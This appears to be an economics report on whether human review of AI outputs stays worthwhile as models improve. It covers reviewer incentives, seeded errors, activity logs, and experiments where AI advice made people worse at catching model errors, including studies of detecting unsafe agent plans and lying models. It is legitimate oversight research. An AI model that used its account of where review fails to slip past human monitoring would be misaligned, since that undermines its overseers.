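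At 30,000 decisions a week, keeping total harm from rising above the original $20,000 requires $6.80 of review per decision instead of $4.61. The extra review costs $66,000 a week and prevents $40,000 of loss, so the firm won't do it voluntarily even if it bears every loss itself. Catalini and colleagues suggest setting an acceptable total of harmful output and letting deployment grow only as alignment or verification improves. Such a limit would restrict volume, which is what makes total harm grow in the example.

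### Tasks with many dependent steps

True complementarity can arise when one mistake ruins a whole piece of work. The economist Michael Kremer called this the O-ring theory, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks, where output depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a radiologist who no longer sorts routine scans and can concentrate on difficult diagnoses.

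This supports more human work on the remaining tasks, which may or may not include checking the machine. If a machine's accuracy on its own task rises from 98% to 99.8%, the value of doing the other tasks well rises by about 2%, while the value of checking the machine's output falls by 90%. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, develop a theory in which tools that enhance mental abilities may or may not complement human judgment in general, depending on the type of tool.

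Long chains of AI work make a better case for complementarity. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) considers a task that succeeds only if every step does. At 95% accuracy per step, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time. Checking each step prevents errors from ruining later steps, and the paper concludes that checking becomes more valuable as the chain gets longer.

Applying this to the three models in the running example gives a surprising result for a 200-step task where checks catch and repair half the errors.

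| Error rate per step | Success without checks | Success with checks | Gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 11.6 points |
| 0.2% | 67.0% | 81.9% | 14.9 points |
| 0.02% | 96.1% | 98.0% | 1.9 points |

Checking is worth more with the 0.2% model than with the 2% model. With the 2% model, most tasks contain several errors, so catching one rarely saves the task. In general, accuracy and checking are complements when the expected number of uncaught errors per task is above one, and substitutes when it is below one. At the boundary, a task succeeds about 37% of the time. Few firms would rely on a system that succeeds less often than that, so accuracy and checking are complements mainly for tasks that AI can barely do. A better model can make such a task worth checking, but further improvements then reduce the value of checking.

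But firms may keep moving to longer tasks. A 200-step task with the 0.2% model fails about as often as a 20-step task with the 2% model. If task length always grows as fast as accuracy, checks remain as valuable per task as before. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) suggests that this growth could come in jumps, because longer AI chains become worthwhile only after quality passes a threshold. Longer chains also have fewer hand-offs from machine to person, which leaves fewer convenient moments for someone to check the work.

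Bad checks also do more damage in a chain of steps. Suppose a checker repairs 80% of errors but flags 1% of correct steps and spoils a tenth of those. With the model that errs on 0.02% of steps, these checks would reduce the success rate of the 200-step task from 96% to 81%. According to *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, checking avoids this only if it repairs a larger share of steps than it breaks.

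### Better tools for reviewers

AI can also improve checking, for instance by highlighting the passages in a file that a reviewer should read first. Unlike a more accurate model, such a tool changes the catch curve rather than the model's error rate. In the exponential curve that Huang and colleagues use, 1 − exp(−αs), s is checking effort, and a better tool raises the skill parameter α. The running example measures s in dollars and sets α at ½, so a tool that makes each dollar of review twice as productive raises α to 1.

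| Model error rate | Best review spending, old tool | Best review spending, new tool | Expected loss, old tool | Expected loss, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9.21 | $5.30 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.2% | $4.61 | $3.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.02% | $0 | $0.69 | $2.00 | $1.00 |

The new tool raises spending only for error rates between 0.01% and 0.04%, where the firm previously spent less than $1.39 per decision. Below 0.01%, even the better tool isn't worth using. Above 0.04%, the firm needs less money to catch the errors worth catching. Better tools are therefore a weak reason to expect larger oversight budgets, but they improve safety. The new tool halves expected loss with all three models, whereas replacing the 2% model with the 0.2% model left expected loss at $2.

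*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) predicts that cheaper machine evaluation will increase the total amount of evaluation. It compares this to the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource can raise total consumption of it. The table is consistent with this prediction, because the firm does more checking even though it spends less on it. With the old tool, the new level of checking would cost $10.60 per decision for the 2% model, compared with the $9.21 the firm used to spend.

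The effect is clearest when each check has a fixed cost. If a tool halves the cost of the $5 check, the break-even error rate falls from 0.056% to 0.028%, and a firm whose model has an error rate between the two starts checking every decision. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* lists several reasons cheaper evaluation might not lead to much more of it, including the low value of the extra checks, legal limits on automation, and the cost of human review of the evaluator's results.

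Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI evaluator working without a person, which this report counts as model quality, may share the blind spots of the model it checks. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of errors in tests. The firm expects it to cut the 2% model's error rate to 0.2%, so it spends $4.61 per decision on human review. If half of the model's real errors come from a shared blind spot and the evaluator misses all of those, it catches only 45% of errors, and 1.1% of decisions are still wrong when they reach the reviewers. The firm then loses $11 per decision to errors instead of the $2 it expected, and should have spent $8.01 on review.

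## The case that oversight stays useful but becomes harder to pay for

Both arguments so far assume that spending e dollars on review buys the catch rate q(e). In practice, the firm buys hours of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer decides how carefully to read. Careful reading is tiring and rarely turns up an error when the model is good, so some reviewers will approve most outputs after a glance. Bastani and Cachon argue that preventing this costs more as the model improves. A firm may then stop paying for review that would still be worth its cost if the firm could see how hard its reviewers worked.

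### Effort the firm can't see

Economists call this a hidden-effort problem. The firm sees results but not effort, and it can infer less about effort from results as errors become rarer. A reviewer who approves 1,000 outputs from the 2% model without reading them lets through about 20 errors, and the firm will probably notice. With the 0.02% model, the same reviewer has an 82% chance of letting through no errors.

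If the firm could fine its reviewers, hidden effort would cost it nothing extra. Suppose it fines the reviewer the full $10,000 for each uncaught error. The reviewer then faces the same trade-off as the firm and makes the same choice, which for the 0.2% model is $4.61 worth of effort per decision. The fines average $2 per decision, so the firm has to pay $6.61 to make the job worth taking. The fines cover the firm's losses from errors, so its total cost is $6.61, the same as when it could see the effort.

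But few reviewers could pay a $10,000 fine, and few would take a job that carried one. Economists therefore usually assume limited liability, so pay can fall to zero after a bad result but no lower. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) builds a model of hidden effort on this assumption. The model implies that the reward for a good result must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by how much care raises the chance of a good result. For someone checking an AI system, care can raise that chance by at most p, because the output is already right the rest of the time.

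### Why the price rises as errors become rare

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a firm that gives tasks to reviewers who see an AI system's answer, which is wrong with probability p. Each reviewer chooses an effort level s from 0 (submitting the AI's answer unchanged) to 1 (catching every error). Effort has diminishing returns and becomes more unpleasant as it increases. The reviewer knows p and the pay rule, and chooses the effort that maximizes the value of the pay minus the unpleasantness of the effort.

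In their simplest case, the catch rate equals s and the effort costs the reviewer s²/2, here in dollars. Suppose the firm pays a reward R for each correct output. A little more effort raises the chance of earning the reward in proportion to p, so the reviewer chooses s = pR. To get a 50% catch rate, the firm has to set R at 0.5/p.

| Model error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per task | Loss prevented per task, at $10,000 per error |
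|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $25 | $24.75 | $100 |
| 0.2% | $250 | $249.75 | $10 |
| 0.02% | $2,500 | $2,499.75 | $1 |

The effort costs the reviewer only 12.5 cents per task. The pay is so much higher because nearly all of it rewards the model's accuracy. A reviewer who did nothing would still collect an average of $24.50 per task with the 2% model and $2,499.50 with the 0.02% model. In both cases, effort adds 25 cents to the average.

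Yin and colleagues prove that if reviewers care only about average pay, expected pay under any linear scheme must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Checking a random sample of outputs doesn't help, because a firm that checks one output in 50 and pays only for those has to make the reward 50 times as large.

They describe Bastani and Cachon's result, which the pair call the human-AI contracting paradox, as a special case of this theorem. According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon expect rational managers to respond in three ways. Managers may limit or delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

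All three responses appear in the simple case if each uncaught error costs the firm $10,000. With the 2% model, the firm does best to pay $50 per correct output, which secures full effort and leaves no uncaught errors, so each decision costs $50. With a 1% model, full effort would cost $100 per decision, and so would leaving errors unchecked. The firm is therefore better off keeping the 2% model until it can adopt one with an error rate below 0.5% and drop review. Switching to the 0.2% model lowers its cost to $20 per decision, but uncaught errors rise from none to one in 500.

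The example favors the less reliable model because full effort costs little and catches every error. With the catch curve from the running example, paying for correct outputs costs so much that the firm would abandon review even with the 2% model. Its total cost would be $281 per decision with the best reward, compared with $200 with no review. Firms do employ people to check systems that make more errors than this, which suggests that they have cheaper ways to motivate reviewers.

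Fahn and colleagues predict another response, in which the firm keeps the job but stops paying for careful work. They assume that AI makes passable work much easier but excellent work only a little easier, so motivating the extra effort for excellent work becomes more expensive. Firms may then replace well-paid jobs that involve judgment and verification with low-paid jobs that require only satisfactory output. In some cases, both the worker and the firm are worse off than they were without AI.

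A firm can also make errors easier to anticipate. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose all the errors of the model with the 0.2% error rate fall in one tenth of the tasks, and reviewers can recognize those tasks. The error rate in that tenth is 2%, so a $25 reward there is enough for reviewers to catch half the errors, and the average cost over all tasks drops from about $250 to $2.48. In the same article, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing its output or fixing it.

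Cachon also recommends anything that makes inspection quicker or easier. This helps less in the simple case, because a tool that halves the effort inspection takes also halves the reward the firm has to pay, but the reward doubles again the next time the model's error rate halves.

### Other ways to pay for accuracy

A flat reward per correct output is a crude scheme, and a firm could instead make pay rise steeply near perfect accuracy. Yin and colleagues show that this slows the growth in cost but doesn't stop it. Let x be the share of outputs that are correct. Effort changes x only in proportion to p, so to motivate a given effort, pay has to rise with x at a rate of at least some constant divided by p. The share of wrong outputs, 1 − x, is never larger than p. If one pay rule has to work for every model, its slope at accuracy x must therefore be at least C/(1 − x), where C depends on the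 effort the firm wants. Adding up these slopes gives the minimum expected pay:

Expected pay ≥ C · ln(1/p)

This formula assumes that reviewers care only about average pay, and the minimum is higher for those who dislike risk. The formula's minimum grows much more slowly than 1/p. It slightly more than doubles from the 2% model to the 0.02% model, while the flat reward grows a hundredfold.

The proof relies on a single pay rule for all error rates, but a firm can write a new contract when it gets a new model. Suppose it pays a bonus only if every output in a batch is correct, and increases the batch size as the model improves, from 50 outputs for the 2% model to 500 for the 0.2% model and 5,000 for the 0.02% model. Bonuses of about $41, $412 and $4,122 then produce a 50% catch rate, and expected pay stays at about 50 cents per task.

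The theorem is also limited to pay that depends on whether the final output is correct. A firm usually knows what the AI proposed, so it can instead pay the reviewer for each error fixed. A reward of $25, $250 or $2,500 per correction gives the reviewer the same incentive as the rewards in the table, but the firm pays it only when the reviewer corrects an error. The expected pay is 25 cents per task, whatever the error rate.

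These alternatives also have drawbacks. To award the batch bonus, the firm has to find out whether any of 5,000 outputs was wrong, and if it could do that cheaply, it wouldn't need reviewers. Paying for corrections requires less checking, since the firm only has to examine the outputs the reviewer changed, but it tempts reviewers to change correct outputs in the hope of a reward.

The rewards also become rare. With the 0.02% model, a reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day and catches half the errors earns a $2,500 reward about once in 100 working days. Risk-averse reviewers will discount such a reward heavily. If a reviewer values each payment at its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, the expected cost of paying for corrections rises from $6.25 per task with the 2% model to $625 with the 0.02% model.

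### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the firm deliberately show reviewers a wrong AI answer on a small share of tasks, ρ. The firm knows the right answer and pays a bonus b if the reviewer corrects the mistake. Reviewers can't tell which tasks contain seeded errors, so they have a reason to check every one.

In the simple case, the reviewer chooses s = ρb. If the firm seeds 2% of tasks and pays $25 for each seeded error that a reviewer corrects, the catch rate is 50%. The expected bonus is 2% × 50% × $25, or 25 cents per task. This cost doesn't depend on the model's error rate, so it is the same with all three models.

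| What the firm pays for | 2% model | 0.2% model | 0.02% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each correct output | $24.75 | $249.75 | $2,499.75 |
| A batch with no errors | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Each genuine correction | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Each seeded error corrected | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Effort itself, if the firm could see it | $0.125 | $0.125 | $0.125 |

The table gives expected pay per task for a 50% catch rate and leaves out the cost of checking results and preparing seeded errors. On average, seeding costs the same as paying for corrections, but the payments are far more regular. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day earns a seeded-error bonus about once a day.

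Companies that pay people to label data already mix in tasks with known answers, often called gold questions, and base bonuses or penalties on them. These aren't enough when an AI also answers the questions, because it will get most of them right and a reviewer can pass by accepting its answers. A gold question rewards checking only when the AI's answer is wrong, so Yin and colleagues count gold questions among the schemes that fail.

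Seeding holds down the cost of reviewer effort but doesn't make that effort more valuable. If each error costs $10,000, a review that catches half of them prevents $1 of loss per task when the model has a 0.02% error rate, well above the review's 25-cent cost. At a 0.002% error rate, it would prevent only 10 cents of loss, so the firm should buy less review. Better models therefore justify less oversight when a firm can motivate its reviewers cheaply. The contracting paradox gives firms a reason to drop review too early, but it doesn't imply that review keeps its value however good the model gets.

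Seeded errors can themselves do harm. If a firm seeds errors into 2% of its 10,000 weekly decisions, it creates 200 errors, and reviewers with a 50% catch rate miss 100 of them. The firm has to remove those 100 before anyone acts on them. The 0.02% model makes two errors in an average week and reviewers miss one of them, so overlooking a single seeded error adds as many uncaught errors as the model does in a week.

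Airports have used seeding for many years. Threat-image projection software inserts fictional images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and screeners find out afterwards that the threat wasn't real. Seeding is therefore practical in routine, high-volume work. But screeners search the images themselves instead of correcting a model's answers, so this precedent supports the use of seeded errors more than it supports the theory about bonuses.

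The method fails if reviewers can recognize the seeded errors, because they can then check only those and skip the rest. If they recognize only some of them, the method still works, but less well. For example, if reviewers think an ordinary task has a 1.6% chance of being seeded, instead of the true 2%, a $25 bonus produces a 40% catch rate instead of 50%. The firm can restore the 50% rate by raising the bonus to $31.25.

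Yin and colleagues suggest making seeded errors hard to recognize by reusing mistakes that the AI made and people corrected. The supply of such mistakes shrinks as the model improves. At 10,000 decisions a week, the model with a 0.02% error rate makes about two errors and reviewers catch one, but the firm needs 200 seeded tasks. The firm would have to reuse old errors repeatedly, take them from earlier models, or invent them. Corrected errors also leave out every kind of error that reviewers have always missed, so the bonus rewards people for looking for familiar mistakes.

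Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Yin and colleagues argue that this matters less for tasks such as proofreading, where reading the text takes most of the effort and mistakes are easy to fix. That is true only if reviewers have to read everything to find the invented error, rather than just skim.

No one has tested the scheme in this form with real reviewers. Yin and colleagues ran it on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers, and found that it cost about 70% to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise statistical estimates. It still did better when the simulated reviewers responded only a quarter to three quarters as strongly to bonuses as the firm expected. But they were programmed to respond to bonuses, so the savings don't show that real reviewers would.

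### Activity logs and professional pride

The contracting paradox disappears if the firm can observe effort. Review software can record how long a reviewer had a file open, which pages they scrolled through and whether they consulted the original documents. Mitchell and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among their remedies for weak oversight of AI agents, and they treat oversight quality as something a firm can measure. In Huang and colleagues' model, rewarding visible checking leads more workers to check the AI's output.

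However, time and clicks are easier to observe than attention. A reviewer who earns a bonus for spending three minutes on each file can leave the file open for three minutes without reading it. Logs make it easy to catch someone who approves 50 files in a minute, so organizations can use them to enforce a minimum review time. Above that minimum, effort stays at least partly hidden.

Staff may also object. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta installed software that recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and screen activity on employees' computers. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it, and Meta had scaled the program back by June. Meta wanted the recordings to train AI, which many employees believed would replace them, so a log meant only to check reviewers' work might meet less resistance.

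Employers often motivate workers by paying more than other jobs do and dismissing anyone they catch slacking. Gans and Landry show that the threat of dismissal weakens when the worker is training an AI replacement, because the job will end anyway if the training succeeds, so the firm has to pay an even higher premium. Reviewers can be in this position, since their corrections are useful for training the next model.

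Many reviewers are doctors, lawyers or accountants who care about their work and their reputation. Whether this solves the problem depends on what they care about. If they care about missed errors, their motivation to check weakens as errors become rare, just as it does with a financial reward. Suppose a reviewer in the running example regards each missed error as a personal loss of $500. With the 2% model, that reviewer puts in $3.22 worth of effort per decision and catches 80% of errors without any bonus. With the 0.2% model, the same reviewer does no checking, because the personal loss would have to exceed $1,000 to make it worthwhile. With the 0.02% model, the loss would have to exceed $10,000.

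A reviewer who would feel dishonest signing a report without reading it has a reason to read it that doesn't depend on the error rate. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative states that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. This is plausible for reviewers who mainly want to avoid mistakes, but too sweeping for those who would read the report out of duty.

### When workers decide whether to use AI

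So far the worker has decided only how carefully to check. In the model by Huang and colleagues, the worker can also do the task by hand, and the abrupt changes arise from this option. In their illustrative example, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and an AI system succeeds 65% of the time. A worker who is fast at the task but poor at spotting the AI's errors does it by hand. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, the same worker does better to give the task to the AI and not check its output, because the effort saved is worth more to the worker than the lower chance of success. The success rate on the task then falls from 75% to 70%, even though the AI system has improved.

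The worker can rationally accept this because they have less to lose from a failure than the institution does. If the AI keeps improving, the loss of quality is temporary, because unchecked AI work becomes better than the worker's own once the AI succeeds more than 75% of the time.

In this model, the best amount of checking for AI work shrinks smoothly to zero as a worker's skill at spotting errors falls. If each check had a fixed cost, checking would instead stop suddenly.

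Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, examine how misjudging the AI affects workers who must decide how many projects to take on and how much of their limited time to spend on each. If workers judge the AI correctly, a larger and more capable model always raises the combined output of the person and the AI, because workers spend less time on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too quickly, and over some range a larger model lowers combined output. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of a similar effect among recruiters, who made worse decisions with a high-quality AI than with a low-quality one.

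The same thing can happen in the running example. Suppose reviewers bear the firm's losses, judge the 2% model correctly, and miss errors in only 0.02% of outputs. The firm then adopts the 0.2% model, which the reviewers believe has an error rate of 0.02%. They stop checking, so 0.2% of outputs contain uncaught errors, ten times as many as with the worse model. This requires the reviewers to overrate the new model more than the old one. If they had underestimated both error rates by a factor of ten, they would have let through 0.2% in both cases, and the better model would have done no harm.

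Qi and Wang consider two remedies. A firm can correct workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when workers overrate it. Or it can charge workers part of the cost of running the AI, so that they take on fewer projects and put more effort into each. Charging the full cost can raise profit when the AI is cheap to run, but as the cost rises the firm has to bear more of it, or workers will stop using the AI.

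Workers who underrate the AI put more effort into each project than is best for them. This can benefit the firm, which wants more effort than they would otherwise choose. Correcting their beliefs may therefore lower the firm's profit, so a firm that knows its model is better than its reviewers think may have a financial reason not to tell them.

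## Whether reviewers catch the errors that better models still make

The running example assumes that $2 of review catches 63% of errors, whichever model made them. Each of the three positions needs a figure like this, and the only measured one so far is Huang and colleagues' estimate of about 9% for a single clinician. Experiments can give better estimates, but they have to analyze the cases the model got wrong separately. A reviewer who approves everything from the model with a 2% error rate is right 98% of the time but catches no errors. Reviewers also spoil some correct outputs, so a team's overall accuracy can hold steady while its catch rate falls.

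### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The recruiter experiment that Collins mentions dates from 2022. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and decide whether each candidate's math ability was high enough for an interview. The résumés came from a survey that had tested people's math skills, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85%, or almost always. Dell'Acqua assigned the AIs at random and told recruiters how accurate theirs was.

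| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The accuracy and time figures add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without AI.

Recruiters with the 85% AI were one percentage point less accurate than those with the 75% AI, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. They also scored 0.2 points lower on a ten-point scale that also accounted for confidence, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The difference in effort is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé.

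The recruiters worked less, but they did not simply accept the AI's recommendations. If they had, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. The experiment therefore supports using a weaker AI only where a person must make the final decision. A firm that could let the AI decide would have done better with the 85% accurate AI and no recruiter.

### When people do worse than the AI they are checking

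In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to find the cases where a person improves on an AI's judgment. They tested it on fact-checking, and in August 2026 they revised the paper to cover a much newer model.

Their method uses a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability x that it is true. The probabilities are calibrated, so 80% of the statements the AI rates at 80% are true. Someone who always sides with the AI is therefore right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never do worse than that, because they would overrule the AI only with good reason. Where V(x) is below this baseline, the organization gets more right answers by leaving the case to the AI.

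In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true. They saw the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each statement of being true, and they could search the web. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. Between those values they did better, and at 50% they were right 62% of the time. The best design therefore automates the cases where the AI is confident and sends the rest to people.

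The second stage tested this design and four others on about 2,000 new participants. The best design was right 74.9% of the time, close to the predicted 75.1%. The AI alone scored 73.3%, and people who saw the AI's probability and decided every case scored 72.3%. Hiding the AI's probability from people in the cases they decided made almost no difference, so the gain came almost entirely from dividing up the cases rather than from people and AI working on the same one.

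People did worse than a confident AI mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's probability correctly would add only 0.1 points. Professionals may differ, since an earlier study found that radiologists undervalued the AI's advice but did not overrate their own judgment.

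People also put in less effort, but this had little effect on their accuracy. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's assessment was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. Showing people the AI's probability reduced the accuracy of their independent judgment by only 0.1 percentage points on average, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. Paying people to be vigilant would therefore have recovered little of the accuracy lost in this experiment.

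### What changes with a much better model

Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-4o were replaced by GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with access to web search. They kept V(x) from the first stage and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's.

| Who decides | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| A person decides every case, with the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
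| Best design | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people in the best design | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-4o, having a person decide every case was slightly more accurate than using the AI alone. With Sol, it is 3.4 percentage points less accurate, because people would overrule a better model too often. The best design still sends one statement in seven to a person, but its advantage over the AI alone shrinks from more than two points to less than half a point. The same people add less to a better model, as expected if model quality and oversight are substitutes.

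A small gain in accuracy can be worth buying. Agarwal and colleagues put the gain with Sol at 0.4 percentage points. If an error costs $10,000, that is worth $40 per decision, or almost $290 for each statement sent to a person. Participants in the first stage took 47 seconds per statement. Choosing the right cases for review is worth more here than reviewing more of them, since having people decide everything would lose the firm $340 per decision compared with using Sol alone.

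The estimate for Sol uses no new participants and assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. That assumption may fail, because the statements on which Sol has low confidence may be harder for people too. The answer key also contains mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. If that proportion holds across all of Sol's apparent errors, its real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%.

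Even on the original labels, the best design leaves many errors in statements that no reviewer will see. It sends people the statements that Sol gives a 33% to 69% chance of being true, so Sol would be wrong on 31% to 50% of them. Those account for four to seven errors in every 100 statements overall. The other seven to nine errors are in statements on which Sol was confident.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

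In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's AI model. The AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote among them.

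On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people's majority vote was instead more accurate, at 71.3% compared with the AI's 60.5%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

These figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the doubtful sentences. The other 125 were in sentences that nobody checked under this arrangement. A firm that reviews only doubtful cases may therefore miss more than half of its model's errors, even if its reviewers catch every error in the cases they check.

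Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences. When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters without help were right 61.5% of the time. Raters who saw search results and quoted evidence, but not the AI's opinion, were right 64.0% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. When the AI's verdict was right, the same evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. The evidence helped people confirm correct answers more than it helped them find errors. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy further when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse at noticing when it was wrong.

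Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with evidence-only help and a majority vote, compared with 89.3% without help. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the unassisted figure came from an earlier round. By the last round, individual raters working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%. By then, evidence no longer made raters more accurate, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

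### When help spreads the model's errors

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), a larger study, found a bigger drop in the catch rate. The researchers collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They chose questions that were hard for AI models. Anthropic's Sonnet was right on 65.3%, and the majority of three people working without help was right on 62.5%.

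In one form of help, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In another, Gemini broke the question into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy changed little (61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's), but people's accuracy fell sharply on the questions the model got wrong.

| Study and type of help | Model's error rate | Share of the model's errors that people got right |
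|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, no help | 39.5% | 61.5% |
| Jain and colleagues, evidence only | 39.5% | 64.0% |
| Shi and colleagues, no help (Sonnet's errors) | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, three answers from Sonnet | 34.7% | 20.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, no help (Gemini's errors) | 36.6% | 36.2% |
| Shi and colleagues, parts filled in by Gemini | 36.6% | 21.8% |

The rows for Jain and colleagues cover only the doubtful sentences and give individuals' accuracy, while those for Shi and colleagues give majority votes.

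If a firm adopted every correction that these people made, Sonnet's help would increase the number of uncaught errors by about a quarter. A firm that tracked only overall accuracy would hardly notice the increase. People often missed the right answer even when Sonnet had suggested it. On a set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong but one of its other suggestions was right, only 11% of those who picked a suggestion chose the right one.

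Shi and colleagues did not assign people to the different kinds of help in a way that could show cause and effect, and they tested each kind with only one model. They also counted the model as wrong if its separate answer to the question was wrong, even though that answer may have differed from the advice people saw. But the direction of their result agrees with what Jain and colleagues found when they showed raters the AI's reasoning and verdict.

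The people who worked without help never saw the AI's answer, so they were giving a second opinion rather than reviewing. Their errors overlapped less with either model's errors than the two models' errors did with each other. This supports Catalini and colleagues' warning that an AI evaluator may share the blind spots of the model it checks. If a firm could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the people, accuracy would rise from 65.3% to 78.0%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of settings for making that choice, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the more accurate source alone.

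Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, suggests that seeing the AI's answer first might matter because engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards tend to check the list instead of looking for hazards it omits. The argument is theoretical, but it points to a practical alternative in which people do their own analysis before they see the AI's. This makes review more expensive because the reviewer has to repeat much of the original task.

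### Replacing a second reader in breast screening

The strongest evidence from real work comes from a Swedish trial in which AI replaced much of the second reading of mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every image. In AI-supported screening, an AI scored each image from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

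| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review that also reports a 44.2% drop in the number of readings. Interval cancers are those that screening failed to find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the trial's results are consistent with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. That range excludes the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

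In this trial, the clinic found more cancers with much less reading by radiologists, which supports the argument for cutting review. But the trial did not test whether radiologists catch an AI's mistakes. At least one radiologist read every image, and the results combine the effects of the scores, the help with spotting cancers and the remaining second readings. A separate Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the AI without people. According to the review, the AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met that study's standard for being no worse.

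A better model may improve on the cases that reviewers already catch but not on the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the AI version from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

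### Rare errors

In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong on 12% to 37% of cases, but the running example's models are wrong on 2% or less. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual explanation, that people looking for rare targets demand stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner. They find fewer targets and also raise fewer false alarms.

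The largest measurement comes from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which analyzes millions of luggage searches in the smartphone game Airport Scanner and reports that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items. The detection rate fell by a similar number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared. This is worrying for medicine, where about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer but some of its specific signs appear in fewer than 0.05%.

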